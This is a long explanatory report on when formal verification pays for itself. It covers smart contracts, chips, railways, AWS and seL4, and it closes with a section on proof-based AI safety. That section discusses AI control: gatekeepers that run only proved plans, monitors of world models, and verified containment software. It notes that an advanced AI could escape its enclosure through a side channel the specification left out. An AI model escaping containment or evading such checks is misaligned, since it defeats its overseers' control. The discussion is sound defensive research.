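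Models have improved quickly at the easier task of completing proofs for existing programs. On DafnyBench, a set of such problems, the best result was originally about 68%, and about a year later the best single model solved about 89%. Bursuc and colleagues report a rise to 96%, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that covers the same re-test, explains that this is the share solved by at least one of several models, so 89% is the fairer comparison with 68%.

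All of these tasks are much smaller than a lending protocol. Lean Squad is a better sign of practical use. It is an automated system that chooses what to verify in existing software, writes the specifications and proves them. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reports over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real codebases, with almost no human labour, and real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The number of theorems is weak evidence of their importance, but the bugs show that at least some of the specifications were useful.

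Programmers have also started combining AI with proofs in Ethereum's own infrastructure. Buterin's essay *A shallow dive into formal verification* (2026) describes developers who write EVM bytecode or other low-level instructions directly and prove them correct in Lean. One project, evm-asm, is building a complete EVM this way. The EVM adds 256-bit numbers, but the target processor handles only 64 bits at a time, so one addition takes 30 instructions, which add the numbers in four pieces and carry the overflow from each piece to the next. Few people would want to check thousands of such lines by eye. Under Buterin's approach, AI can write the fast version, people read a simple version of the same program, and a proof shows that the two always give the same result.

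### GPT-5 compared with provers

AI can also judge whether a property holds without producing a proof. Bartoletti and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 667 questions about whether a contract had a property stated in English. The contracts ranged from a toy bank to a simplified version of Aave, and many versions contained deliberate mistakes. GPT-5's F1 score was 92%. F1 combines the share of "true" verdicts that are right with the share of true properties that the model identifies. GPT-4 scored 25 to 30 points lower.

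GPT-5 scored higher than SolCMC and Certora's prover on the properties those tools can express. It also handled properties they can't express, such as whether users can always withdraw their ether. Even when a property was true and the researchers had translated it faithfully, they often had to add assumptions or intermediate steps before Certora's prover could verify it.

But 92% is too low for a guarantee. If each verdict independently had a 92% chance of being right, the chance that all 25 verdicts on a wallet like Safe were right would be about 12%. A claimed violation is easier to trust than a claimed proof, because someone can run it. Bartoletti and Lipparini use AI to turn a suspected violation into a test that demonstrates it.

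GPT-5 was perhaps most useful for checking specifications. Its verdicts led the researchers to mismatched English descriptions in Certora's reports on Safe and infiniFi. The prover could not have found these mismatches because it does not process the English descriptions.

### Specifications as the bottleneck

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős for about $200 each, according to deeptechstars in *Formal verification, explained*. By late 2026, AI had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely, but a protocol's developers have to work out what to prove. Writing specifications therefore takes up more of the remaining work as proofs get cheaper.

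Experiments with AI have already exposed flawed or incomplete specifications. Bursuc and colleagues found that a handful of their specifications had trivial solutions, either because AI had translated them badly or because the people who wrote them had left something out. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system produced proved solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming contest problems that had been restated as formal specifications. Only 6 passed the contest's own tests, while 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory, because their specifications did not require efficient programs. On Ethereum, where users pay for each computing step, a contract could be provably correct but too expensive to use.

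Optimists reply that a specification is still much easier to check than a program. Kleppmann expects writing a specification to be far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and thinks AI can help translate between English and formal rules. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a person needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which are much smaller than the proof. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, recommends simpler programming languages, so that more people can compare the formal definitions with what they know.

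Some software has no short statement of correctness, as Bogdan Vasilescu of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out in The New York Times' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). Buterin therefore expects formal verification to work best where the goal is much simpler than the program. Systems that produce zero-knowledge proofs fit well because their code is very complicated but their main guarantee is only that a certified result is correct. Lending protocols are less suitable because a specification has to cover prices, interest and the ways borrowers might combine functions.

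### The break-even rule with new prices

In the earlier break-even example, a protocol faced a 2% yearly chance of losing $500 million, and a proof that would stop 30% of exploits cost $2.4 million a year. That was a bad purchase for a payer who bore 20% of the loss. Suppose now that AI doubles the chance of an exploit, cuts the price of the proof to a tenth, or does both:

| Change | Yearly benefit to payer | Yearly cost | Worth buying? | Smallest potential loss that justifies it |
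|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.6m | $2.4m | No | $2bn |
| Attacks twice as likely | $1.2m | $2.4m | No | $1bn |
| Proof at a tenth of the price | $0.6m | $0.24m | Yes | $200m |
| Both | $1.2m | $0.24m | Yes | $100m |

In this example, cheaper proofs matter more than more frequent attacks. With both changes, the payer needs to bear only 4% of the loss, down from 80% under the original assumptions.

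The result depends on the whole price falling. If half of the original $2.4 million pays for people to write and review the specification, and AI makes only the other half ten times cheaper, the proof costs $1.32 million. That is more than its benefit of $1.2 million when attacks are twice as likely, so it is not worth buying. Even if the whole price falls tenfold, to $240,000, a delay that costs $1 million would raise the total to $1.24 million, which is also more than the benefit.

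AI also improves the alternatives to proof. For a few dollars, a developer can run the same agents an attacker would use before launching the software. If these agents catch two-thirds of the flaws that a proof would have found, the proof stops only 10% of the exploits that would otherwise happen. The benefit of the proof falls to $0.4 million, which still exceeds its cost of $0.24 million, but the smallest loss that justifies a proof rises from $100 million to $300 million.

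Small protocols still have little reason to buy a proof. For a protocol that would lose $413,000 if attacked, the median in the ack3 data, a proof would prevent about $5,000 of losses a year even at the doubled attack rate.

### Signs of new demand

In the 2026 essay, Buterin presents formal verification as part of the answer to AI attackers. He considers these attackers a serious but temporary problem, because software contains a limited number of bugs and defenders can also use AI to find them. In his view, proofs speed up a long improvement in security that also comes in large part from safer languages and better testing.

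The trading firm Jane Street changed its mind more sharply. Minsky (2026), in *Formal methods and the future of programming*, writes that the firm had considered formal methods too expensive for nearly all its software for 25 years but is now hiring a team to work on them. AI has made proofs cheaper. It also produces a lot of code that people have to check, and a prover could do some of that checking. Minsky adds that models still need human guidance through a complex proof.

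Jane Street runs its own software with its own money, so it bears nearly all the cost of a bug. Kleppmann notes that most developers don't, because the cost falls on their users. The firm's decision is therefore good evidence that proofs have become more attractive to a buyer who bears a large share of the loss (a high b in the break-even rule). A DeFi team that bears a fifth of the losses could still decline proofs at the same prices.

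New suppliers are also appearing. The start-up in The New York Times' story began with AI for mathematics and is moving into code verification. Sergey (2026), one of the designers of Scilla, announced in October that he had co-founded &Truth, a company that aims to prove all the world's software correct and secure. Founders and investors evidently expect demand, but a company's launch is not evidence of sales.

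Kleppmann predicts that formal verification will become mainstream, and that habit will soon limit its use more than technology does. Asking Solidity developers again how often they use a prover would test this directly for smart contracts. The survey in which 7% said they often used the SMTChecker closed in March 2026, before most of these changes.

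## Other industries: chips, aircraft, operating systems and cloud services

Some organisations paid for formal verification long before AI made it cheaper. Intel began using it seriously after a flawed chip cost the company $475 million, and the Paris metro operator wanted it for driverless trains. These buyers knew what correct behaviour was and had a direct stake in getting it, which is less often true of DeFi teams.

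### The Pentium division bug

In October 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault to a table that the chip used to estimate each digit of the answer. The method tolerates an estimate that is slightly too high, because the next digit can be negative and correct it. But five of the table's 2,048 entries contained 0 instead of 2, an error too large for later digits to correct.

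Only about one in nine billion random divisions reached a faulty entry, and most of the wrong answers were still right to eight or nine digits. Intel had found the flaw in its own tests that May, considered it trivial and quietly corrected later chips. When the press reported the bug, Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. The outcry grew, and in December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. A week later, Intel offered a replacement to everyone.

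The flaw did little harm. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter it once every 27,000 years, while IBM, which had a competing processor, suggested every few days. *Intel's $475 million error* mostly supports Intel's estimate, but anyone could reproduce the wrong answer at home, which made the flaw hard to play down. Customers kept buying, and according to Intel's 1994 annual report, sales of Pentium computers set records throughout the crisis. The bug was expensive because Intel had to pay to replace the chips, whereas Balancer's depositors lost their own money and then left.

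Intel could not correct the Pentium with a software update because the chip's internal instructions were permanent. Its next processor, the Pentium Pro, allowed small corrections. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips* (1997) reported that Intel had acknowledged another flaw but expected to repair it with software and replace no chips. Intel went on to expand its use of proof even though repairs had become cheaper.

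### What Intel verified

According to *Chips with Confidence*, a talk by Intel engineer O'Leary (2016), Intel set up a research group for formal verification in early 1995. By 1998 the group had verified the whole arithmetic unit of the Pentium Pro, and from 1999 Intel used formal verification in production. O'Leary cites a 2003 estimate that a similar bug would by then have cost $12 billion, because Intel was selling so many more chips.

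Arithmetic is well suited to proof. An international standard defines the correct result of a division down to the last digit, so engineers don't have to debate what the chip should do. O'Leary contrasts this with most other parts of a chip, whose designers describe their intentions in English, tables and diagrams. Arithmetic also has too many possible inputs to test them all, as with Solidity's 256-bit amounts. An instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs.

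For the Core i7, released in 2008, Intel went further and replaced most testing of one major component with proof. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) describe the project in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification*. The component carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 kinds of internal instruction, and verifying it took about 20 person-years. Three bugs still reached the first manufactured chips, the fewest for any major component, and full-chip testing caught two more that the proofs had missed. Three of these five bugs got through because the formal specification was wrong, and the other two because the engineers had not finished the relevant proofs.

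At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the whole effort cost $6 million. It would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another $475 million recall by 1.3 percentage points. The reduction needed was actually smaller, because the verification team was about the same size as a normal testing team, or slightly larger, so it added little to what testing would have cost.

Kaivola and colleagues explain why the saving on tests mattered. When a company adds proof on top of thorough testing, the tests find most of the bugs and get most of the credit. The few that remain are in obscure parts of the design, so a modest proof effort finds nothing and a large one finds very little. Managers then conclude that proof is a poor investment. Intel had previously limited such extra proofs to areas where a missed bug would be especially visible and costly.

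Reusing proofs lowered the cost further. Many of Intel's arithmetic proofs build on work for the Pentium 4, because each generation of chips has to perform the same arithmetic operations.

### Formal tools in chip design today

Siemens, which sells chip-design software, sponsors a regular survey of the industry with Wilson Research Group. In 2022, engineers checked properties formally in 35% of chip designs and ran automatic formal checks in 32%, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. Siemens' *Part 9*, from the same survey, reports that property checking had grown about 4% a year since 2012, which implies a share of around 23% in 2012. Property checking was much more common in designs with more than ten million gates, the basic switches of a chip, than in small ones.

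Murphy (2024), in *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification*, gives a similar share of 30% to 35% and adds that about half of the reported use consists of ready-made checks, which need no hand-written specification. So even in the industry with the most famous reason to buy proof, most projects don't use it, and many of the others use only its simplest form.

Formal tools have not made chips work reliably on the first attempt. Only 5% of chip projects in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had a working design the first time they manufactured it, down from 14.4% in 2024. The chips have also changed, and the sample includes many designers of AI accelerators, so the drop doesn't show that proof has stopped working. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a product can pass every formal property and still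 fail, because its hardware, software and power supply interact in ways that nobody specified. DeFi protocols have the same problem with bridges and price sources.

### Aircraft

Regulators in the United States and Europe accept the DO-178C standard as the basis for approving airliner software. The standard requires more checking when a failure could do more harm. A supplement, DO-333, explains how manufacturers can use formal methods as part of the evidence for approval. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of replacing unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, with proofs about those pieces.

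A manufacturer can't sell an airliner without extensive checks, so a proof that replaces some of them adds only the difference between its cost and theirs. A DeFi team can launch without tests or proof, so for a team that would otherwise skip both, the full cost of a proof is an extra expense.

DO-178C permits formal proof but doesn't require it, and permission alone has created limited demand. Kleppmann notes that formal methods remain uncommon even among engineers who work on aircraft and medical devices.

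A rule that requires evidence also can't guarantee that the specification is right. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control program repeatedly pushed their noses down. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) explains that the program performed as designed. The design relied on one sensor at a time, and that sensor had failed, so a proof that the code met its specification would have prevented neither crash. Boeing put its costs at about $18.4 billion.

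### Railways

Formal proof has had its clearest commercial success in automatic metros. Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened without drivers in October 1998, and its engineers wrote the safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers using this method start with an abstract mathematical description of what the software must do. They add detail in stages, proving that each stage is consistent with the one before, until the result is concrete enough for a tool to translate into ordinary code.

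For line 14, engineers wrote over 110,000 lines in B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. Lecomte and colleagues report that nobody found a bug in this software after the proof was complete, in later tests or in more than two decades of service. They work for ClearSy, the company behind the main B tool, so they have an interest in the method's reputation. But line 14 is a driverless metro that the public uses every day, so a serious failure would be hard to hide.

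Train-control suppliers benefit greatly from a specification that is much the same in every city, because they can reuse their proofs. Two trains must never occupy the same section of track, and a train that goes too fast must brake. Leuschel (2024), in *Programming in B*, reports that Siemens has adapted the line 14 system for many other lines, and that around 100 metro lines use an Alstom product whose developers also rely on B.

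Lecomte and colleagues conclude from 25 years of such work that companies take little interest in formal methods unless a standard or a customer requires them, or they make a process about ten times faster. The Paris operator was a customer that asked for proof. For smart cards, a change in a standard reduced the need for formal methods. An older version of the Common Criteria, a security standard for computer products, required them from level 5+, but a later version required them only from level 6+.

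Formal methods made it faster to check the data that describe a railway line, such as the positions of its signals. People used to check up to 100,000 items against 1,000 rules by hand, which usually took more than six months. Once engineers had written the rules in B's mathematical language, a program could do the check in minutes. This is a modest use of formal methods that proves nothing about the code that drives the trains, but railway companies adopted it because it saved them work.

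### Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company, uses formal methods although no regulator made it do so and it can usually repair its software quickly. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, two of the company's engineers, describe a range of techniques and reserve full proof for a few critical parts:

- Cedar is a language for stating who may use which data. Engineers proved security properties of a version written in Dafny. They then compared that version with the faster one customers use, by running both on the same inputs.
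- Firecracker keeps different customers' programs apart on shared machines. Engineers proved key properties of the boundary between a customer's program and the host machine.
- For encryption software, engineers proved that faster versions still compute the right results.

For larger systems, AWS mostly checks designs. Engineers model a system as a set of communicating parts, and a tool called a model checker explores the orders in which events could happen. AWS used this method when it changed the index of its storage service, S3, so that users would always see the latest version of a file. The checks exposed several design errors early. Model checking doesn't prove that the final code follows the design, so AWS also compares records of the running system with the model.

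AWS also uses formal methods to make its software faster. Engineers on the Aurora database used a formal model to find a safe way to commit a transaction in 1.5 network round trips instead of two. Another team rewrote the code for RSA encryption on one of Amazon's processors and increased its throughput by up to 94%. Engineers would normally hesitate to change encryption code so aggressively, since a subtle mistake could expose customers' data, but a proof that the new code was correct let them go ahead.

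Brooker and Desai call the returns excellent but publish no total for costs or savings, so outsiders can't check the claim. The mechanism is believable, though, because AWS pays for an enormous amount of computation, and faster code lowers that expense every day.

### seL4 and CompCert

The operating system kernel seL4 shows that a technical success can bring its makers little reward. A kernel is the central program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. As of 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of code, and Kleppmann reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* mentions users in defence and aerospace.

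In May 2021, Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, disbanded the group that had built the seL4 kernel. Its chief executive, Larry Marshall, told a Senate hearing that the technology was mature and open-source, which made it hard to build an industry on, and that the agency's priority was now AI (Sadler, in *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*). Marshall also regretted that an earlier kernel had gone to the chip company Qualcomm for a one-off fee. It had since run on two billion mobile devices without earning royalties.

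In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021), Gernot Heiser, the group's founder, disputed the claim that its work was finished. The proofs did not yet cover computers with several processor cores, or guarantee that programs couldn't leak secrets through the timing of their actions. Heiser also conceded that verified software still cost more to produce than ordinary software, though perhaps not over its whole life. The University of New South Wales took the group in, at first with six months of funding. A Chinese carmaker and a Singaporean research agency had reportedly shown interest in acquiring it.

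People may therefore have valued seL4 despite CSIRO's decision. Anyone could use the kernel free of charge, so CSIRO was paying for work that benefited others. Developers of Ethereum's shared infrastructure are in a similar position to CSIRO's.

The company AbsInt sells commercial licences for CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria spent about six person-years proving that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. The engine maker MTU has used CompCert for control software in emergency generators at nuclear power plants. Engineers in such fields often turn off a compiler's optimisations because they fear hidden mistakes. CompCert lets them use some of these optimisations, so they get faster code as well as more assurance.

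### Five conditions for buying proof

The table compares these cases with smart contracts on five conditions that could make proof worth buying:

| Case | Who bears the loss | Specification | Repair after release | Regulation | Does proof also speed work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's arithmetic | Mostly Intel | Clear and stable | Recall in 1994, often a software update later | None | Yes, it replaced most tests |
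| Aircraft software | Manufacturer, airlines, passengers | Detailed, but sometimes wrong | Slow, needs new approval | Accepts proof as evidence | Sometimes, by replacing tests |
| Automatic metros | Operator, supplier, passengers | Clear and reusable | Slow, needs new approval | Strict safety standards | Yes, for checking data |
| AWS | AWS and its customers | Stable for core services | Usually quick | Not the main reason | Yes, it permits faster designs |
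| seL4 | Its users | Stable | Depends on the device | Matters in some uses | Rarely, so far |
| Smart contracts | Mostly depositors | Clear for tokens, hard for lending and trading | Theft is usually permanent | No general requirement | Little evidence |

Failures are harder to repair in smart contracts than in any of the other cases. Intel could at least replace faulty chips, but a protocol usually can't recover stolen money. Difficulty of repair evidently isn't enough to create wide demand for formal verification. It isn't necessary either, since AWS adopted verification for services that are easier to repair. Nor is regulation necessary, since neither Intel nor AWS needed it to adopt verification.

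Every case where proof lasted had a clear specification that stayed useful for years. The buyer also needed its own reason to pay. Intel faced the cost of a recall, metro suppliers had a customer who insisted, and AWS could run its services faster. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), an interview study of people in industry and research, supports part of this. Interviewees broadly agreed that verification is more likely to be worth its cost for critical or heavily used components.

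These cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and all of them involve organisations that chose proof. Making a company bear the loss doesn't help when the failure is outside the code. The trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million of its own money in 2012 because its staff had failed to update one server.

The comparison suggests where demand for verified contracts could grow. A large exchange that sends its customers to a lending protocol could require proof, as the Paris operator did, without waiting for a regulator. Protocols could also use proofs to replace some of their audits and tests, as Intel did. For version 4, Aave instead paid for proof on top of every other method, the arrangement Intel's engineers found hardest to justify.

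Speed could also matter. Ethereum's users pay for each computing step, so a developer who can prove that a shorter program does the same job can offer them lower fees.

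## What the evidence implies for proof-based AI safety

Chipmakers, metro operators and cloud companies bought proofs when they knew what correct behaviour was and had their own reason to pay. AI developers meet both conditions for some of the software around their models, but not for the models' behaviour in the world. Competition may therefore produce proofs about that software, but it is unlikely to produce proofs that a powerful AI system is safe, even if someone works out how to write them.

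### The original proposals

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only dependable way to control AI more intelligent than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Developers would write down what an AI system must never do, and computers would run the system only if it came with a proof that it complies. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people could let an untrusted AI find the proof and rely on a small, simple checker.

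Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a deadly virus. Under the scheme, the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesis machines and the drones would each need a proof of safety before they could operate, so the plan could fail at any stage.

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, gave the idea a more general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

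- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls the drain of a water tank that holds 100 units. The world model is that each minute, at most 5 units flow in and an open drain removes 10. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Engineers add a rule that keeps the drain open for the next minute whenever the level is 80 or more, and otherwise let the AI decide. If the level starts below 80, it can never pass 85, because it rises by at most 5 from below 80 and falls by at least 5 from 80 or above. This limit holds whatever the AI does, so nobody has to understand its reasoning.

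Now suppose a storm brings in 20 units a minute. The level can rise from 79 to 99 in one minute and to 109 in the next, even with the drain open. The proof is still valid, but the tank overflows because the world model was wrong.

### Proofs about models, their code and their surroundings

Proof-based AI safety can mean proving properties of a model's behavior, of the software it writes, or of the infrastructure around it. Some of these are far harder than others.

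A language model calculates its output from billions of numbers. One way to prove something about this calculation is to replace each number with a range that must contain it, then carry the ranges through every step. The ranges tend to become far too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a method that treats the two x's as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. If each of a model's 100 layers doubled the width of the range, the final range would be about 10^30 times as wide as the first, too wide to rule anything out.

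Better methods keep track of how the numbers are related, but they need much more computation. In *Compact Proofs* (2024), Gross and colleagues proved results about very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The computation required grew almost as fast as the cube of the model's width, so a model 100 times as wide would need nearly a million times as much. Quinn Dougherty, who promotes formal methods for AI security, considers this roughly a negative result. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". Omohundro, on the other side of the debate, agrees that proofs about the inside of large transformers are unlikely to be practical.

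Even with a manageable model, someone would have to define harm. Engineers can specify that a program protects its own data, but to specify that its messages never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, they would need to know the flaws of every system it might contact. DeFi teams have a smaller version of this problem with other people's contracts.

Proving AI-written software correct is much more practical, because the software is an ordinary program. The vericoding tests showed that models already succeed at many small tasks of this kind. The remaining difficulty is mostly in the specification.

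Infrastructure is also ordinary software, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, gives examples of what engineers could prove about it: that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, that sensitive processes stay isolated, and that limits on sending data out always apply. These properties restrict what an AI system can reach, so engineers don't have to predict what it will try to do.

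### Whether such proofs would already exist

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that the market is evidence against the ambitious proposals. Proofs that a drone can't hurt anyone or that a DNA synthesis machine can't make a pathogen would be worth a great deal of money even without advanced AI. Dickson argues that if such proofs were remotely practical, several examples should come to mind, and there are none.

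In the nearest examples, engineers have proved much less. They used a formal tool on part of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so by these figures perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%. DeFi loss records also include large thefts that no proof about contract code could have stopped.

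Smart contract developers often skip proofs even when they are practical, whereas Dickson's argument assumes that people will adopt them. Few Solidity developers use the free prover that comes with the language, and MakerDAO relied for years on an equation that a quick check would have refuted. The absence of a proof is therefore weak evidence that nobody could produce one. But this doesn't help proposals for proof-based AI safety much, since AI developers could also ignore a practical method for proving their systems safe.

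Dickson's argument about the physical world is stronger. The operator of the Paris metro wanted proof and had good reason to want a guarantee that covered the whole railway, but the proofs it got covered the software, not the brakes, sensors or track. Low demand can't explain why the proofs didn't cover the physical parts too.

Omohundro accepts that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence that they are difficult, but replies that more capable attackers make unproved systems more dangerous and that AI makes proofs easier to produce. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026. AI has since gone well beyond that level, so finding proofs is no longer the main obstacle for many problems.

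Omohundro also points out that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, instead of verifying whatever they already have, by putting a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI can use any method to find a plan, but the gatekeeper carries out the plan only if it comes with a valid proof of safety. The rule about the drain is a very simple gatekeeper.

### The problem of the world model

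Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests Python programs on random inputs.

DNA synthesis is the clearest example. To prove that a new sequence is harmless, engineers would need a model of what it does in the human body. The body has around 36 trillion cells, and Dickson describes a 2022 simulation of two billion atoms that covered only 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

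Omohundro answers that the machine doesn't need to judge new sequences. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe ones, and the proof would show only that the machine never makes anything else. That proof is much more realistic, but the board would have to decide which sequences are safe, and its judgment would have no mathematical guarantee. Biologists often need new sequences, so they would have to wait for approval or buy an unrestricted machine. Unless the law requires the restricted machine, its manufacturer could lose those customers.

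Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a different way to deal with an imperfect model. The specification can cap the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. A monitor then checks whether new observations fit the world model, and a simpler backup controller can take over if they don't. In the tank example, a sensor reading of 20 units of inflow would show that the world model had failed. The warning would come too late unless engineers had left enough spare room in the tank or installed a larger emergency drain. Monitoring therefore helps when failures develop slowly or a safe fallback exists, and many physical systems meet one of those conditions.

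To test their disagreement on a small physical system, Hatfield-Dodds and a supporter of the proposals worked out terms for a bet on whether anyone could design a mechanical lock and prove that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds would win if nobody had produced a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. Otherwise, experts would have until the end of 2027 to try to pick the lock. Even this test requires a definition of "pick" that covers methods nobody has thought of.

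Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the suggestion that people use AI only to write verified software, instead of deploying AI systems that can act on their own. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such software couldn't compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The restriction would also be easy to undo, because a user could ask the AI what to do next, carry out the answer automatically and repeat. The blockchains designed for proof lost to Solidity in a milder version of this competition.

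### Hardening the infrastructure around AI

Dougherty makes a narrower case that avoids most of these objections. An attacker can exploit a mismatch between a program and its specification, or between the specification and the world. Proof eliminates only the first kind. Dougherty therefore treats proof as one layer of defence among several and doesn't try to prove that an AI system is "correct".

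Under this plan, engineers would formally verify the software that contains AI systems and the software an escaped AI might attack, such as remote-login programs and power-grid control systems. An AI could run code outside its enclosure only after proving that the code met its supervisors' specification. Dougherty accepts that a sufficiently advanced AI could probably still escape through a side channel, such as a physical effect that the specification left out. The plan therefore depends on AI becoming extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous. AI's progress at writing proofs looks promising so far.

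AI has already made formal verification possible on a large scale. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so compiler bugs can't invalidate them. They average about 1.5 million lines per library, roughly seven times the length of the proof for the seL4 kernel. Nobody could read that much, so trust in the proofs depends on the checker and on exactly which properties were proved. The number of lines doesn't measure how much security the proofs add.

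Another project, Keystone, covers the software that runs language models for their users. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes it as a collaboration with researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university. The software saves time by processing many requests together and reusing earlier calculations. The researchers want to prove that this fast version computes the same mathematical function as a plain one. That function is an unusually clear specification, but a proof wouldn't show that the model's answers are true or harmless.

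This work could pay for itself in the same way as Amazon's verified encryption code, by letting engineers make riskier optimisations. If a developer spent $10 billion a year on running its models, code that was 1% more efficient would save $100 million a year. The cost of improving security is harder to recover, because a safer open-source library benefits everyone, including the competitors of whoever paid for the proofs. Companies will therefore tend to fund too few of them. Some, such as Anthropic, may fund part of this work anyway, but much of it will probably need public money.

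### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the main public funders of proof-based AI safety, has changed its plans considerably. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with the aim of showing that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped such demonstrations would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

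In May 2026, Ammann, the programme's director, explained that ARIA had moved £18 million from training AI models to building formal verification tools because AI was improving faster than expected. ARIA had also concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so it now concentrates on making society more resilient. It changed course partly because it no longer expected enough people to adopt gatekeepers in time, and neither of its reasons was that they are technically impossible. The history of smart contracts would lead us to expect this adoption problem.

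The programme's first practical focus is now cybersecurity, and Keystone is one of the projects it funds. Ammann cites an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood testers' sustained attacks, even on a manned helicopter. ARIA still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. By May it had committed all its funding for tools but had some left for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so it has little time to show results in physical systems.

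### How AI developers compare with DeFi teams

The five conditions from other industries show why proofs about infrastructure have better prospects than proofs about a model's behaviour:

| Condition | Smart contracts | A model's behaviour | Infrastructure around a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | Mostly depositors | Often people who never used the model | Partly the developer |
| Specification | Clear for tokens, hard for lending and trading | Mostly missing | Often clear |
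| Repair after release | Theft is usually permanent | Often quick for the model, impossible for some harms | Usually quick |
| Regulation | No general requirement | Some audits, no proofs | Some audits, no proofs |
| Does proof also speed work? | Little evidence | No, it would probably delay release | Possibly, through faster code |

AI is a harder case than smart contracts mainly because the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or virus may never have been customers of the company whose model the attacker used. If so, they have no business to take away. Depositors in a smart contract protocol chose it and can leave after a theft, which at least gives its founders a reason to worry.

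Specifications are also harder to produce for AI models than for ordinary software. The title of Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* is only a slight exaggeration for ordinary software, and it is close to the truth for a general-purpose AI model. Models also change often, and a proof about one version doesn't cover the next. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, favours continuous monitoring and updating for AI security.

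Customers would also have trouble checking that a proof applied to the model they were using. Anyone can compare a smart contract's proof with the code on the blockchain, but as Dickson points out, someone using a chatbot over the internet can't see what is running. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed ways around this at a meeting in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). They considered cryptographic proofs and secure hardware that could give outsiders evidence about an AI system without full access to it. Ammann also lists the problem as unsolved.

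In other ways AI is the easier case. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or change it within hours, while many smart contracts can't be changed at all. The company loses this option if it publishes the weights or someone steals them. The leading AI companies also have far more money than most DeFi teams, and they own the AI systems that write proofs. They replace their models often, but they can keep the same containment software for years and spread the cost of its proof over many releases.

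Speed may matter more than any of these advantages, because AI companies often release competing models within weeks of each other. Consider a hypothetical developer whose new model will earn $100 million a week. A safety proof would cost $20 million and delay the release by four weeks. Without the proof, the model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion in harm. The proof would prevent 30% of such accidents, for an expected benefit of $300 million a year. If the developer bears 5% of the harm, its share of that benefit is $15 million.

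| Who is deciding | Yearly benefit | Cost of proof | Cost of delay | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who bears 5% of the harm | $15m | $20m | $400m | No |
| Developer who bears all the harm | $300m | $20m | $400m | No |
| Same developer, but rivals must also wait | $300m | $20m | Perhaps $100m | Yes |

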